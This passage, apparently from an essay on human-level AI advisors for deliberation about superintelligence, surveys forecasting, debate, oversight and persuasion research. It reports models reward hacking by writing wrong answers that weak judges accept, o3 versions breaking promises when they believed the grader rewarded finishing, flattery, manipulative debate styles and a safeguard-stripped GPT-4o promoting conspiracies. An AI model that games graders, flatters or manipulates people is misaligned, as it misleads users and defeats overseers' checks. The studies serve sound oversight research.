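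A weaker forecaster can also improve a stronger one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, took 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a betting market, a crowd or a statistical model. They added forecasts from four language models, using a formula that in its simplest form is

combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

Here g is the existing forecast, f is the language model's forecast, and λ sets how far to move from g towards f. If a market's forecast is 70 percent, the model's is 55 percent and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67 percent. The best λ depends on whether the model tends to be right about the direction of the market's errors. If its disagreements with the market are unrelated to those errors, the best λ is zero and the model adds nothing.

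The best language model's squared errors were 25 percent larger than those of the existing forecasts. Adding the models to the existing forecasts still reduced the forecasts' errors by 3.35 percent. The benefit roughly halved when the model saw the existing forecast first, because its answer then added less independent information. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly favours combining independent judgements over having people take advice.

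This favors a cap at human level, since an advisor can help people without outperforming them. But the gain is small, and Tiwari and colleagues could find the right weights only because thousands of earlier questions had known answers, whereas humanity will decide about superintelligence once, or at most a few times.

### The argument from numbers

A single advisor may add only a little, but there could be millions of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could speed up research enormously through numbers alone. Based on trends in early 2025, they expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year and the supply of chips for running it to grow 2.5-fold, which would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. In an online comment, MacAskill wrote that technology would therefore speed up even if AI never got smarter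 than people, although he finds that scenario implausible.

In the model, a hundred times as much research effort makes progress only about thirty times faster, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The paper also predicts that fields that depend on reasoning will speed up more than those that depend on slow experiments. Moral philosophy and strategy need few experiments, so the argument may apply to them better than to medicine. Dai has made a similar suggestion.

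Having many advisors would help with work that can be divided. A foreign ministry might have a dozen people working on a treaty about AI. A million advisors could check the draft against every country's laws, in every official language, and look for ways each signatory might cheat. Small countries would gain most, because they can't afford the staff to do this.

But many ordinary minds can't always replace a better one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against "the world", in which four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people voted on them. Kasparov won. Capping the quality of AIs but not their number would give humanity something like the world team.

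Numbers help even less when the advisors think alike. Suppose their errors average out to zero, and any two advisors' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging N of their forecasts reduces the expected squared error to this fraction of one advisor's:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

If ρ is 0.6, ten advisors reduce the error to 64 percent and a million reduce it to 60 percent, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first ten. The errors of copies of one model might be even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that research on AI forecasting has mostly measured accuracy and paid little attention to shared errors. Adding worse forecasters can also make the combined forecast worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while a team of the best ten nearly tied them.

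### Attention, trust and politics

Those who expect little from general advisors often point out that people have hardly used the AI they already have. *Keep The Future Human* argues this and suggests combining several AI components with ordinary software, so that the whole system is general even though no single component is close to general. If that worked, narrow tools could do some of the work of connecting different fields.

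Deliberation may also be slow for reasons that better advice wouldn't change. Americans took 20 years to agree on a new system for allocating donated kidneys, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, and most of the work on the ten-variable formula went into consulting the people it would affect. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' notice of such meetings. No advisor could have shortened the notice period, though one might have reminded officials to announce the meeting earlier.

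A long reflection period would give people more time, but they would still have jobs and families. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, tried to address this with a public website that gives each user an AI agent as a delegate. The agent interviews the user, remembers their views and joins debates while they are away. Users can correct what it writes. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

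The delegates' opinions were too much alike. On a scale where 1 means that two texts have practically the same meaning, opinions that delegates wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745. The average fell to 0.649 when delegates first interviewed their users about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same four words. Opinions from delegates that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar. The comparison with interviews is rough because only 33 opinions came from them, but it suggests that delegates save people's attention partly by replacing their views with the model's.

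Many people may not want AI involved at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stayed away from a debate about superintelligence, the result would be biased.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a "Scientist AI" that falls between a narrow tool and a general advisor. It would explain and predict but would not pursue goals. One part would generate theories that could account for the available evidence. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories by how probable they are, and would report how uncertain the answer is. Bengio and his colleagues describe the proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop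 it.

Such a system would have knowledge as broad as a general advisor's. It could estimate how likely inspectors are to catch a hidden data centre, and explain which evidence mattered most. It wouldn't try to persuade anyone, because it would have no preference about what people decided. Bengio and his colleagues also want to use it to block other AIs' actions when the estimated chance of serious harm is too high.

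Bengio's design would do less to help people think of options. Someone could ask it to rate 10,000 possible policies and pick the best, but software that kept doing this and acted on the answers would be pursuing a goal after all. It could predict what people would conclude about moral questions after long reflection, but publishing that prediction might change their conclusion or persuade them to stop reflecting. The design also has no built-in limit on its capability, so people would have to cap it during a reflection period, like any other AI.

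### A citizens' assembly, with tools and then with advisors

Suppose a country chooses 150 people at random to meet for six weekends, or about 72 hours, and recommend whether to permit superintelligence. AI could help throughout. *Agora* (2026) cites the researcher McKinney's list of eleven uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, from setting the agenda to drafting the final statement.

With narrow tools, the assembly would run much as assemblies do now. Human experts would give evidence, and a search tool would answer members' questions from approved documents. A forecasting system could estimate the chance that a rival country will leave the treaty within a year. The members would then divide into 15 tables of ten, and something like the Habermas Machine would draft a statement for each table. The same tool could merge these statements in stages, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose for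 larger groups, so members could check each step.

The assembly would probably get a fair account of what its members agreed on. In the 2024 experiment, a representative group of 200 people debated nine British political questions with the machine's help, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change. That group heard no expert evidence, so opinion in this assembly might shift more.

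But the tools might miss a conflict between two pieces of evidence. Suppose a safety researcher tells the assembly that inspectors need to examine three years of a company's records. On another weekend, a privacy lawyer explains that companies must delete those records after one year. Each statement is correct, and a summary would include both. With narrow tools, a member, an expert or an organiser would have to notice that the inspection scheme can't work as described.

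A general advisor that had followed all the evidence could raise the problem that afternoon. It could suggest that a court keep sealed copies of the records, then explain how a company might abuse the arrangement. It could help a nervous member put an objection into words, or point out that the assembly was treating "yes" and "no" as the only answers when it could recommend deciding in ten years, with conditions.

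Giving every member a private advisor might spoil some of this. If each advisor wrote a 5,000-word memo, a member would need about 50 hours to read all 150, which is most of the assembly's time. If the advisors were all copies of one model, they might recommend the same compromise to every member, and the members would then arrive at the tables thinking they had each reached it independently.

The organisers could instead provide two or three advisors, from different developers, and question them in open session alongside the human experts. Members would write down their own views beforehand. This would keep most of the benefit, because someone only needs to spot the conflict over records once. The members would still have to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for earlier cures, and adding more advisors wouldn't make that decision easier.

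## Could people tell good advice from bad?

The members of that citizens' assembly could easily check some of what an advisor told them. For example, a lawyer could look up whether companies must delete their records after a year, as the advisor claimed. But nobody could look up whether a ten-year delay was worth the lives that earlier cures would have saved. Supporters of the capped plan want general advisors partly for help with questions like this, where bad advice is hardest to recognise.

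### Which answers can people check?

People can rely on a proof that a computer has checked, even if very few understand it, and they can judge a forecaster by the accuracy of past predictions.

People deciding about superintelligence would have neither kind of help with the main questions. There is an answer to whether a particular superintelligence would be safe, but people might learn it only by building it, when it would be too late to change their minds. There may be no observation that could show whether one unified future would be better than many different ones.

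People have judged moral ideas before without known right answers to check them against. Aristotle's defence of slavery lost its authority because generations of critics attacked it, including people whose interests and experience were very different from his. This test is slow and can give the wrong result for centuries. A long reflection would leave time for it, if advisors didn't produce new arguments much faster than people could criticise them.

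Most practical decisions involve both claims that can be tested and judgments about how much each claim should count. An assembly could test whether inspectors can find a secret data centre by having someone hide one. It could check many parts of an advisor's case this way and still misjudge how much weight to give each part.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai has a general reason to distrust AI advice on such questions, which he gave in an online discussion with MacAskill. MacAskill had suggested training AI to work on them, so that its help would arrive months earlier than it otherwise would, and making sure that leaders listened to the results. Dai thought this could backfire badly. His argument goes roughly like this:

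1. At present, people can judge progress on these questions only by using their own judgement.
2. Training an AI to do well on them therefore means rewarding the answers that people approve of.
3. It may be easier for an AI to win people's approval than to make real progress.
4. So the advice may seem better and better without improving, and people, who tend to be overconfident, may act on it.

Dai only implies the second step, but it describes how companies train models on tasks without an answer key. They use ratings from people, or from an AI that stands in for people. The argument doesn't require the AI to want to deceive anyone. A student whose teacher doesn't know the subject may learn to write essays that sound right, because those essays get good marks.

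Dai mentioned that researchers who use language models as judges in training seem to run into this problem constantly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, which had no answer key, judged its answer correct. The researchers did have the key. As training went on, the judge approved more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems rose to about 73 percent and then fell, because the model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With an even weaker judge, accuracy started falling sooner.

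That is good evidence for Dai's third step, at least when the judge is a weak AI. The problem would be worse in philosophy. The researchers could see accuracy falling because they knew the right answers, but a company training a model on moral questions would see only the rising approval and wouldn't know when to stop training.

### Pleasing the grader

A model might also learn from training a more general strategy of working out what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards and producing that. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, the model behaves the same way as one that aims at what its developers intended.

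Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Using invented documents, they trained one copy of each version to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy to believe the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

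| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. On 14 coding tests about harmless matters of style, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described conflicts between users and developers and left out the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

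The experiment tested unfinished models on coding work, so it doesn't show how often a finished advisor would put approval ahead of truth. The 9 percent could be encouraging, since the late version mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But graders can reward honesty only if they can recognise it, and it is harder to check whether a model gave its real reasons for a moral conclusion than whether it kept a promise.

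Some of this may still be present in released models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent and very unwise. He thinks it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He also considers it "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one experienced user's impression, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is also negative.

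When the judge is a person, flattery may be the easiest way to win approval. Kenton and colleagues list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that graders tend to reward by mistake. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that people who rate answers often prefer flattering or persuasive ones to truthful ones.

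Flattery would be especially harmful in a deliberation because it differs from person to person. An AI advisor could tell a cautious assembly member that caution was wise and an eager one that delay would lead to deaths, and both would become more certain. MacAskill has a similar worry about extremely partisan AI advisors that reinforce what their users already believe.

People can test for flattery without knowing the right answer. They can put the same question to an advisor twice, once as a user who favours building superintelligence and once as a user who opposes it. If the advisor agrees with both, at least one of its answers is unreliable. An advisor that gives both users the same answer could still be wrong, but not because it tailored its answer to each user's view.

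### Would people do better without AI?

Another participant in Dai and MacAskill's discussion listed several positions and asked MacAskill which, if any, he held. One position includes two replies to Dai, though the participant agreed with Dai that a long pause would be best.

According to the first reply, AI doesn't have to be infallible. If companies could build AIs that matched or surpassed the best human philosophers on the problems philosophers discuss now, there would be no particular reason to expect the AIs to make mistakes on new problems more often than humans. Different conclusions wouldn't show that the AIs were mistaken, because nothing makes human philosophers' conclusions special.

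This reply is right that AI shouldn't have to meet a standard that no human meets. Philosophers also get jobs and readers by convincing people who have no answer key. But someone would have to establish that the AIs were as good as the best philosophers. If Dai is right, people could do this only by reading the AIs' work and deciding whether it impressed them, which a model trained for approval would be good at doing. Training also puts far more pressure on a model to be convincing than a career puts on a philosopher, because the model is scored on vast numbers of answers, while the philosopher may publish only a few dozen papers.

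The second reply compares AI with the people who would actually make the decisions, probably hurried politicians who fall far below the standard of the best philosophers. According to the position put to MacAskill, Claude already reasons better about philosophy than the American president, Elon Musk or the general public, and starts from better values, so people should hand the philosophical thinking over to AI.

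Dai answered that different people might get very different answers from AI. He asked whether anyone knew what answers about philosophy Musk was getting from Grok, his own company's model. A hurried leader who consulted a flattering advisor might just get better arguments for the same hurried opinions.

The second reply is most persuasive if there is no pause. Under a cap, people would have years to think, and could compare AI advice with the conclusions of universities, courts and citizens' assemblies as well as with the views of a tired president. Supporters of the cap can't rely much on an argument about hurry, because the cap is supposed to remove it. Hurry would matter more under Plan A, in which the economy doubles about every year and politicians would have many other emergencies to deal with.

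Dai thinks an AI good at strategy might help persuade leaders to trust good advice. But then the leaders would be relying on one AI's judgement to decide whether to rely on AI.

### Letting advisors argue

One precaution, called debate, is to have a second AI attack the first one's advice while a person or a weaker AI judges between them. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones, since an opponent has to find and point out only one flaw. They usually compare debate with a single advisor who argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge. In experiments, they often assign this advisor the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in earlier studies did worse with such an advisor than with a debate. When the advisors were human, many of the judges' errors came from advisors who obscured the relevant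 evidence.

The best recent evidence about human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 507 non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about a technology. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns each.

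| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One advisor arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two advisors debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two advisors debating, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Reading a debate clearly helped people choose the true statement, but hearing from a single advisor didn't. Even after a debate, more than 40 percent chose the false statement, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, as three quarters of the judges who were at least 85 percent sure after the debate were right. Discussing the debate in small groups made no further difference to accuracy, so an assembly might do better to have members vote separately than to press them to agree.

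Liu and colleagues tested whether style could defeat the procedure. They gave 369 people debates about detective stories in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tricks may be smaller. Still, the advantage persisted even though both sides had the same facts and could answer each other.

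Having AI do the judging would save people's time, but it worked less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, outvoted judges who were right gave in about twice as often as outvoted judges who were wrong. When the panel had a mixture of models, judges who were wrong gave in more often. This is another reason to get advisors from more than one developer.

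*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain why the results differ so much. In the study, one AI proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem and a critic agreed or disagreed. Neither had to defend something it thought was false. The critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairings of models, where the share of wrong answers the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. After a single good criticism, further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

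Developers can also use debate during training. Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. Accuracy peaked at about 75 percent, compared with 73 percent without the critic and 77 percent for a model trained with the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, which a company would badly need if it couldn't measure accuracy.

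In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answers, and the debates worked because one side could point to something the judge could check. A debate about whether to permit superintelligence would also contain many checkable claims, and a critic could expose a false statistic or a hidden assumption about inspectors. But debate couldn't settle how much risk is worth taking, so it would be most useful for correcting factual mistakes before people made that judgement themselves.

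### Saying "I don't know"

Advice would be easier to use if advisors admitted when they didn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and the humanities. For all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the test measures how often it gave a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

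The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is 4 percent, the lowest of any model tested. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting. Yet Astra answers more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. An advisor may therefore be among the most knowledgeable available but still be one of the less trustworthy on questions it can't answer correctly.

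Suppose two advisors each know the answers to 65 percent of the questions. On the rest, one guesses 59 percent of the time and the other 4 percent. Leaving partial answers aside, about 24 percent of the first advisor's answers will be wrong, compared with about 2 percent of the second's. A user who can't tell a guess from knowledge has to check everything the first advisor says.

The wide range suggests that guessing depends partly on developers' choices and doesn't simply disappear as models become more capable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had reduced its rate from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The later Astra's 59 percent comes from a newer version of the test with harder questions, so it may not mean that OpenAI's models have become worse. During a reflection period, governments could require advisors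 to have a low rate, much as they require shops to have accurate scales.

That would help with factual questions. For moral questions, testers have no list of right answers to show them when an advisor should be unsure. Some developers might train their advisors to express doubt about every moral question, but expressing doubt can also be a way to please the reader.

### What the cap would contribute

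Kokotajlo's case for stopping at expert level assumes that human experts can check the work of AIs no better than themselves. Research on supervision supports him to some extent. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels 2025) studied how often weaker AI systems can successfully oversee stronger ones in four games, using a rating scale like the one for chess players. A player with a 400-point advantage on that scale would expect to win about ten games out of eleven. With a gap of that size, the estimated success rate for oversight was 52 percent in debate and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three games. These estimates are for overseers working up in stages, using each model they had checked to help check a stronger one. The rates fell further for stronger systems, so keeping the gap small seems very valuable.

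However, the size of the gap depends on who is reading the advice. A tax lawyer might be able to check tax advice from an advisor as good as the best tax lawyers. A nurse on the citizens' assembly couldn't, and the tax lawyer would be no better than the nurse at checking advice on virology. This is another reason to set the cap near the level of a competent professional. But Elasky and colleagues found that critics help only when they are better judges than the people or AIs they assist. A critic at the reader's level would add little, so a cap low enough for people to check the advice themselves would also make debate between advisors less useful.

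Speed could cancel much of what the cap gains. Suppose that N advisors think s times as fast as a person, and that checking a piece of work takes a fraction c of the time a person would need to write it. Keeping up with them would take

N × s × c

full-time checkers. If checking takes a tenth as long as writing, one advisor working at a hundred times human speed needs ten people to check its output, and a million such advisors need ten million. (This assumes that the advisors keep office hours.) People could have other AIs do most of the checking, but then they would need some way to know that the checkers were reliable.

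People could also read only a small part of what the advisors wrote, such as the most convincing argument for each option. But this would bring back Dai's problem, even if nobody trained the advisors to be persuasive. Imagine a careful reader who would see through 999 of every 1,000 bad arguments for some conclusion. A single bad argument would hardly ever fool that reader. If the advisors produced 1,000 different ones, the chance that the reader would miss the flaw in at least one is

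1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If one piece of advice were wrong but unusually persuasive, an office that read all the advice and passed on the most convincing piece would quite likely choose it. This could happen even if every AI advisor were honest and no cleverer than the reader, because choosing the most convincing advice would be enough to mislead people. Some of the advisors could look for flaws instead, which would help as long as people had time to check what they found.

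Length causes a similar problem. In early versions of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic could write as much as it liked. Its criticisms grew much longer, and it soon won almost every time because the judge favoured longer arguments. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, although the limit also stopped the critic from explaining some points properly.

A reflection period could ration advice in a similar way. Each developer's advisor might publish one short memo on each question, and human and AI critics might then have several months to respond before anyone voted. The advisors would lose most of their speed on questions whose answers nobody can check, but they could still work at full speed on proofs, forecasts and translations.

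## Would the cap make advisors less able to manipulate people?

A common fear is that a superintelligence could talk people into almost anything. If it advised humanity on whether to build more machines like itself, humanity might not really be making the decision. Human-level advisors sound much safer, because people have dealt with lawyers, salespeople and politicians for centuries, and even the best of them often fail to persuade anyone.

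This argument assumes that an AI persuades people mainly by being clever. Experiments with more than 100,000 people suggest that its training methods, its speed and the amount of information it supplies matter at least as much. A cap on quality would directly limit how clever the AI is, but not these other factors.

Most of these experiments measure persuasion in general, which can be honest. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses people's judgement, for instance by deceiving them, and it uses many of the same skills as honest persuasion.

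### What makes an AI persuasive

In the largest study, 76,977 people in Britain each talked about politics with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side of an issue (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). People rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how many points each change to the AI or its method added to the shift in agreement.

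| Change | Extra persuasion (points) | Would a cap on quality prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 | Yes |
| Newer post-training for GPT-4o | 3.5 | Only if it also raised the model's scores on the cap's tests |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 | No |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | No |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | No |
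| A conversation instead of one written message | 2.9–3.6 | No |

A model's capability does have some effect on how persuasive it is. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which more capable models were clearly more persuasive, while weaker ones often hardened people's original opinions. But if the trend in the table's first row held throughout, the thousandfold gap between Aguirre's limit on training compute and MIRI's would make a difference of less than five points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

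Training for persuasion needs few resources. The researchers trained one model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the prediction model selected the most promising. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training Llama took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so even MIRI's draft agreement would permit a model of that size, with official approval.

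The models were also more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In an election experiment in Canada, the AI's persuasive effect fell by more than half when it couldn't cite facts and data, according to Science in Poland.

However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same instruction to use facts didn't make models more persuasive overall. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half. In the study's transcripts, people changed their minds most when the AI urged them to do something specific, such as calling a state representative. Citing sources made no measurable difference. The researchers hadn't assigned these tactics at random, though, and an AI may be more likely to suggest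 a phone call to someone it has already persuaded.

Personal tailoring probably matters less than people fear. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people each debate GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. Without the details, the odds were 22 percent higher, which could easily be chance.

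The study's direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data contained a calculation error, and Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many people had taken the study to show that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the wider evidence on tailoring as conflicting.

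In the same debates, GPT-4 without personal data did no better than people, possibly because it wrote less than they did. The researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage.

### AI against human persuaders

In 2024, Thomas Costello and two colleagues found that three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) took this as a sign that AI could have large and durable effects on beliefs people care about.

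It was less clear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the available comparisons and found practically no difference on average. Results varied a lot with the model, topic and form of conversation.

Human persuaders in such studies often had little reason to try hard, but Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid theirs for success in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Some of the 1,242 participants took a quiz that paid for right answers, while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. They chose the answer the persuader wanted 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 percent when it was a person.

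| Help with the quiz | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.2% |
| A person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| A person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed people even though it was far below the expert level that Plan A would allow. DeepSeek v3, which the researchers tested later, did no better than people overall, but it was better at misleading them.

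In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI on voters during the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Science in Poland puts the American effects at about four times those of political advertising in 2016 and 2020. Among about 1,500 Canadians, the effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of the paper. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from advertisements.

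Chen and colleagues tested whether AI or a campaign advertisement did more to raise support for giving immigrants without legal status cheaper college tuition. Conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. But the advertisement lasted a minute at most, so part of the AI's advantage may come from people spending longer with it. Claude was the most persuasive model in both of the paper's experiments, and Grok was generally the least.

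The hardest test so far is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 competed with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations. One group was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

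| Persuader | Average change of opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The final row compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, so its two figures add up to slightly more.)

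The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. It may have helped a little, but the improvement could be due to chance. No human persuader scored above the AI's average.

The AI won largely because it wrote so much. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

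So the AI argued about as well as a coached champion, message for message, and won by delivering several times as much material. An inspector who compared single messages of equal length might correctly judge it to be at human level. Plan A's ceiling wouldn't remove this advantage, because it doesn't limit speed. A lower cap might not remove it either, since an advisor with slightly worse arguments could still supply three times as many.

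The AI was also more persuasive when real money was at stake. In a separate experiment, people talked to an AI or to canvassers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Running many copies of an AI would widen the gap. The canvassers who argued about politics had typically each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A thousand copies, each having one 14-minute conversation at a time, would hold that many in under two and a half hours.

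All of this happened in text, between strangers, among people who had signed up for paid studies. A friend, a family doctor or a good speaker in the same room might still be more persuasive than the AI.

### How far could persuasion go?

No AI in these experiments came close to being able to persuade anyone of anything. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an AI combining every method they had studied would shift people's views by about 16 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

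The effects also fade. In that study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When people in the 2026 contest were asked again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither were the effects on donations.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a limit. In the study, 25,982 Americans gave their opinion on a political issue, most of them after reading one short message by a person or by one of 24 models. On the simplest estimate, doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points. But the best-fitting curve flattened so sharply that a model a hundred times the estimated size of the leading models of 2024 would gain only about 1.25 points. Larger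 models had done better mostly because they wrote clearly and stayed on topic, which the leading models already did perfectly.

That limit applied to single messages, and conversations have already exceeded it. In the British experiments, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so a limit on one method of persuasion doesn't show how well the next method will work.

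A superintelligence might have methods that nobody has tried in an experiment. It could spend years learning what persuades a particular person, or coordinate the advice it gave to that person's family, doctor and employer. It could also earn people's trust by telling them the truth many times before it lied. Some psychologists think there are hard limits to how far anyone can change another person's mind, but tests on existing models can't settle whether those limits would apply to a superintelligence.

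The cap would therefore be a precaution against extreme persuasive ability that may not exist, which seems sensible when the decision is irreversible. Capped advisors could still be strong persuaders, since existing models already beat very good human persuaders.

A reflection period would also remove one of the main obstacles to AI persuasion, which is that few people outside a paid study want to discuss immigration policy with a machine for fifteen minutes. People deliberating about superintelligence would willingly consult their AI advisors, talk with them for as long as necessary, and ask them what to think.

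### Truth, lies and rival advisors

An advisor's persuasion can help a deliberation when it corrects people's false beliefs about inspections or the risks of AI. The quiz takers who had Claude arguing for the right answer did much better than those who worked alone.

AI seems able to promote false beliefs about as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they weren't sure about. GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, then argued for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

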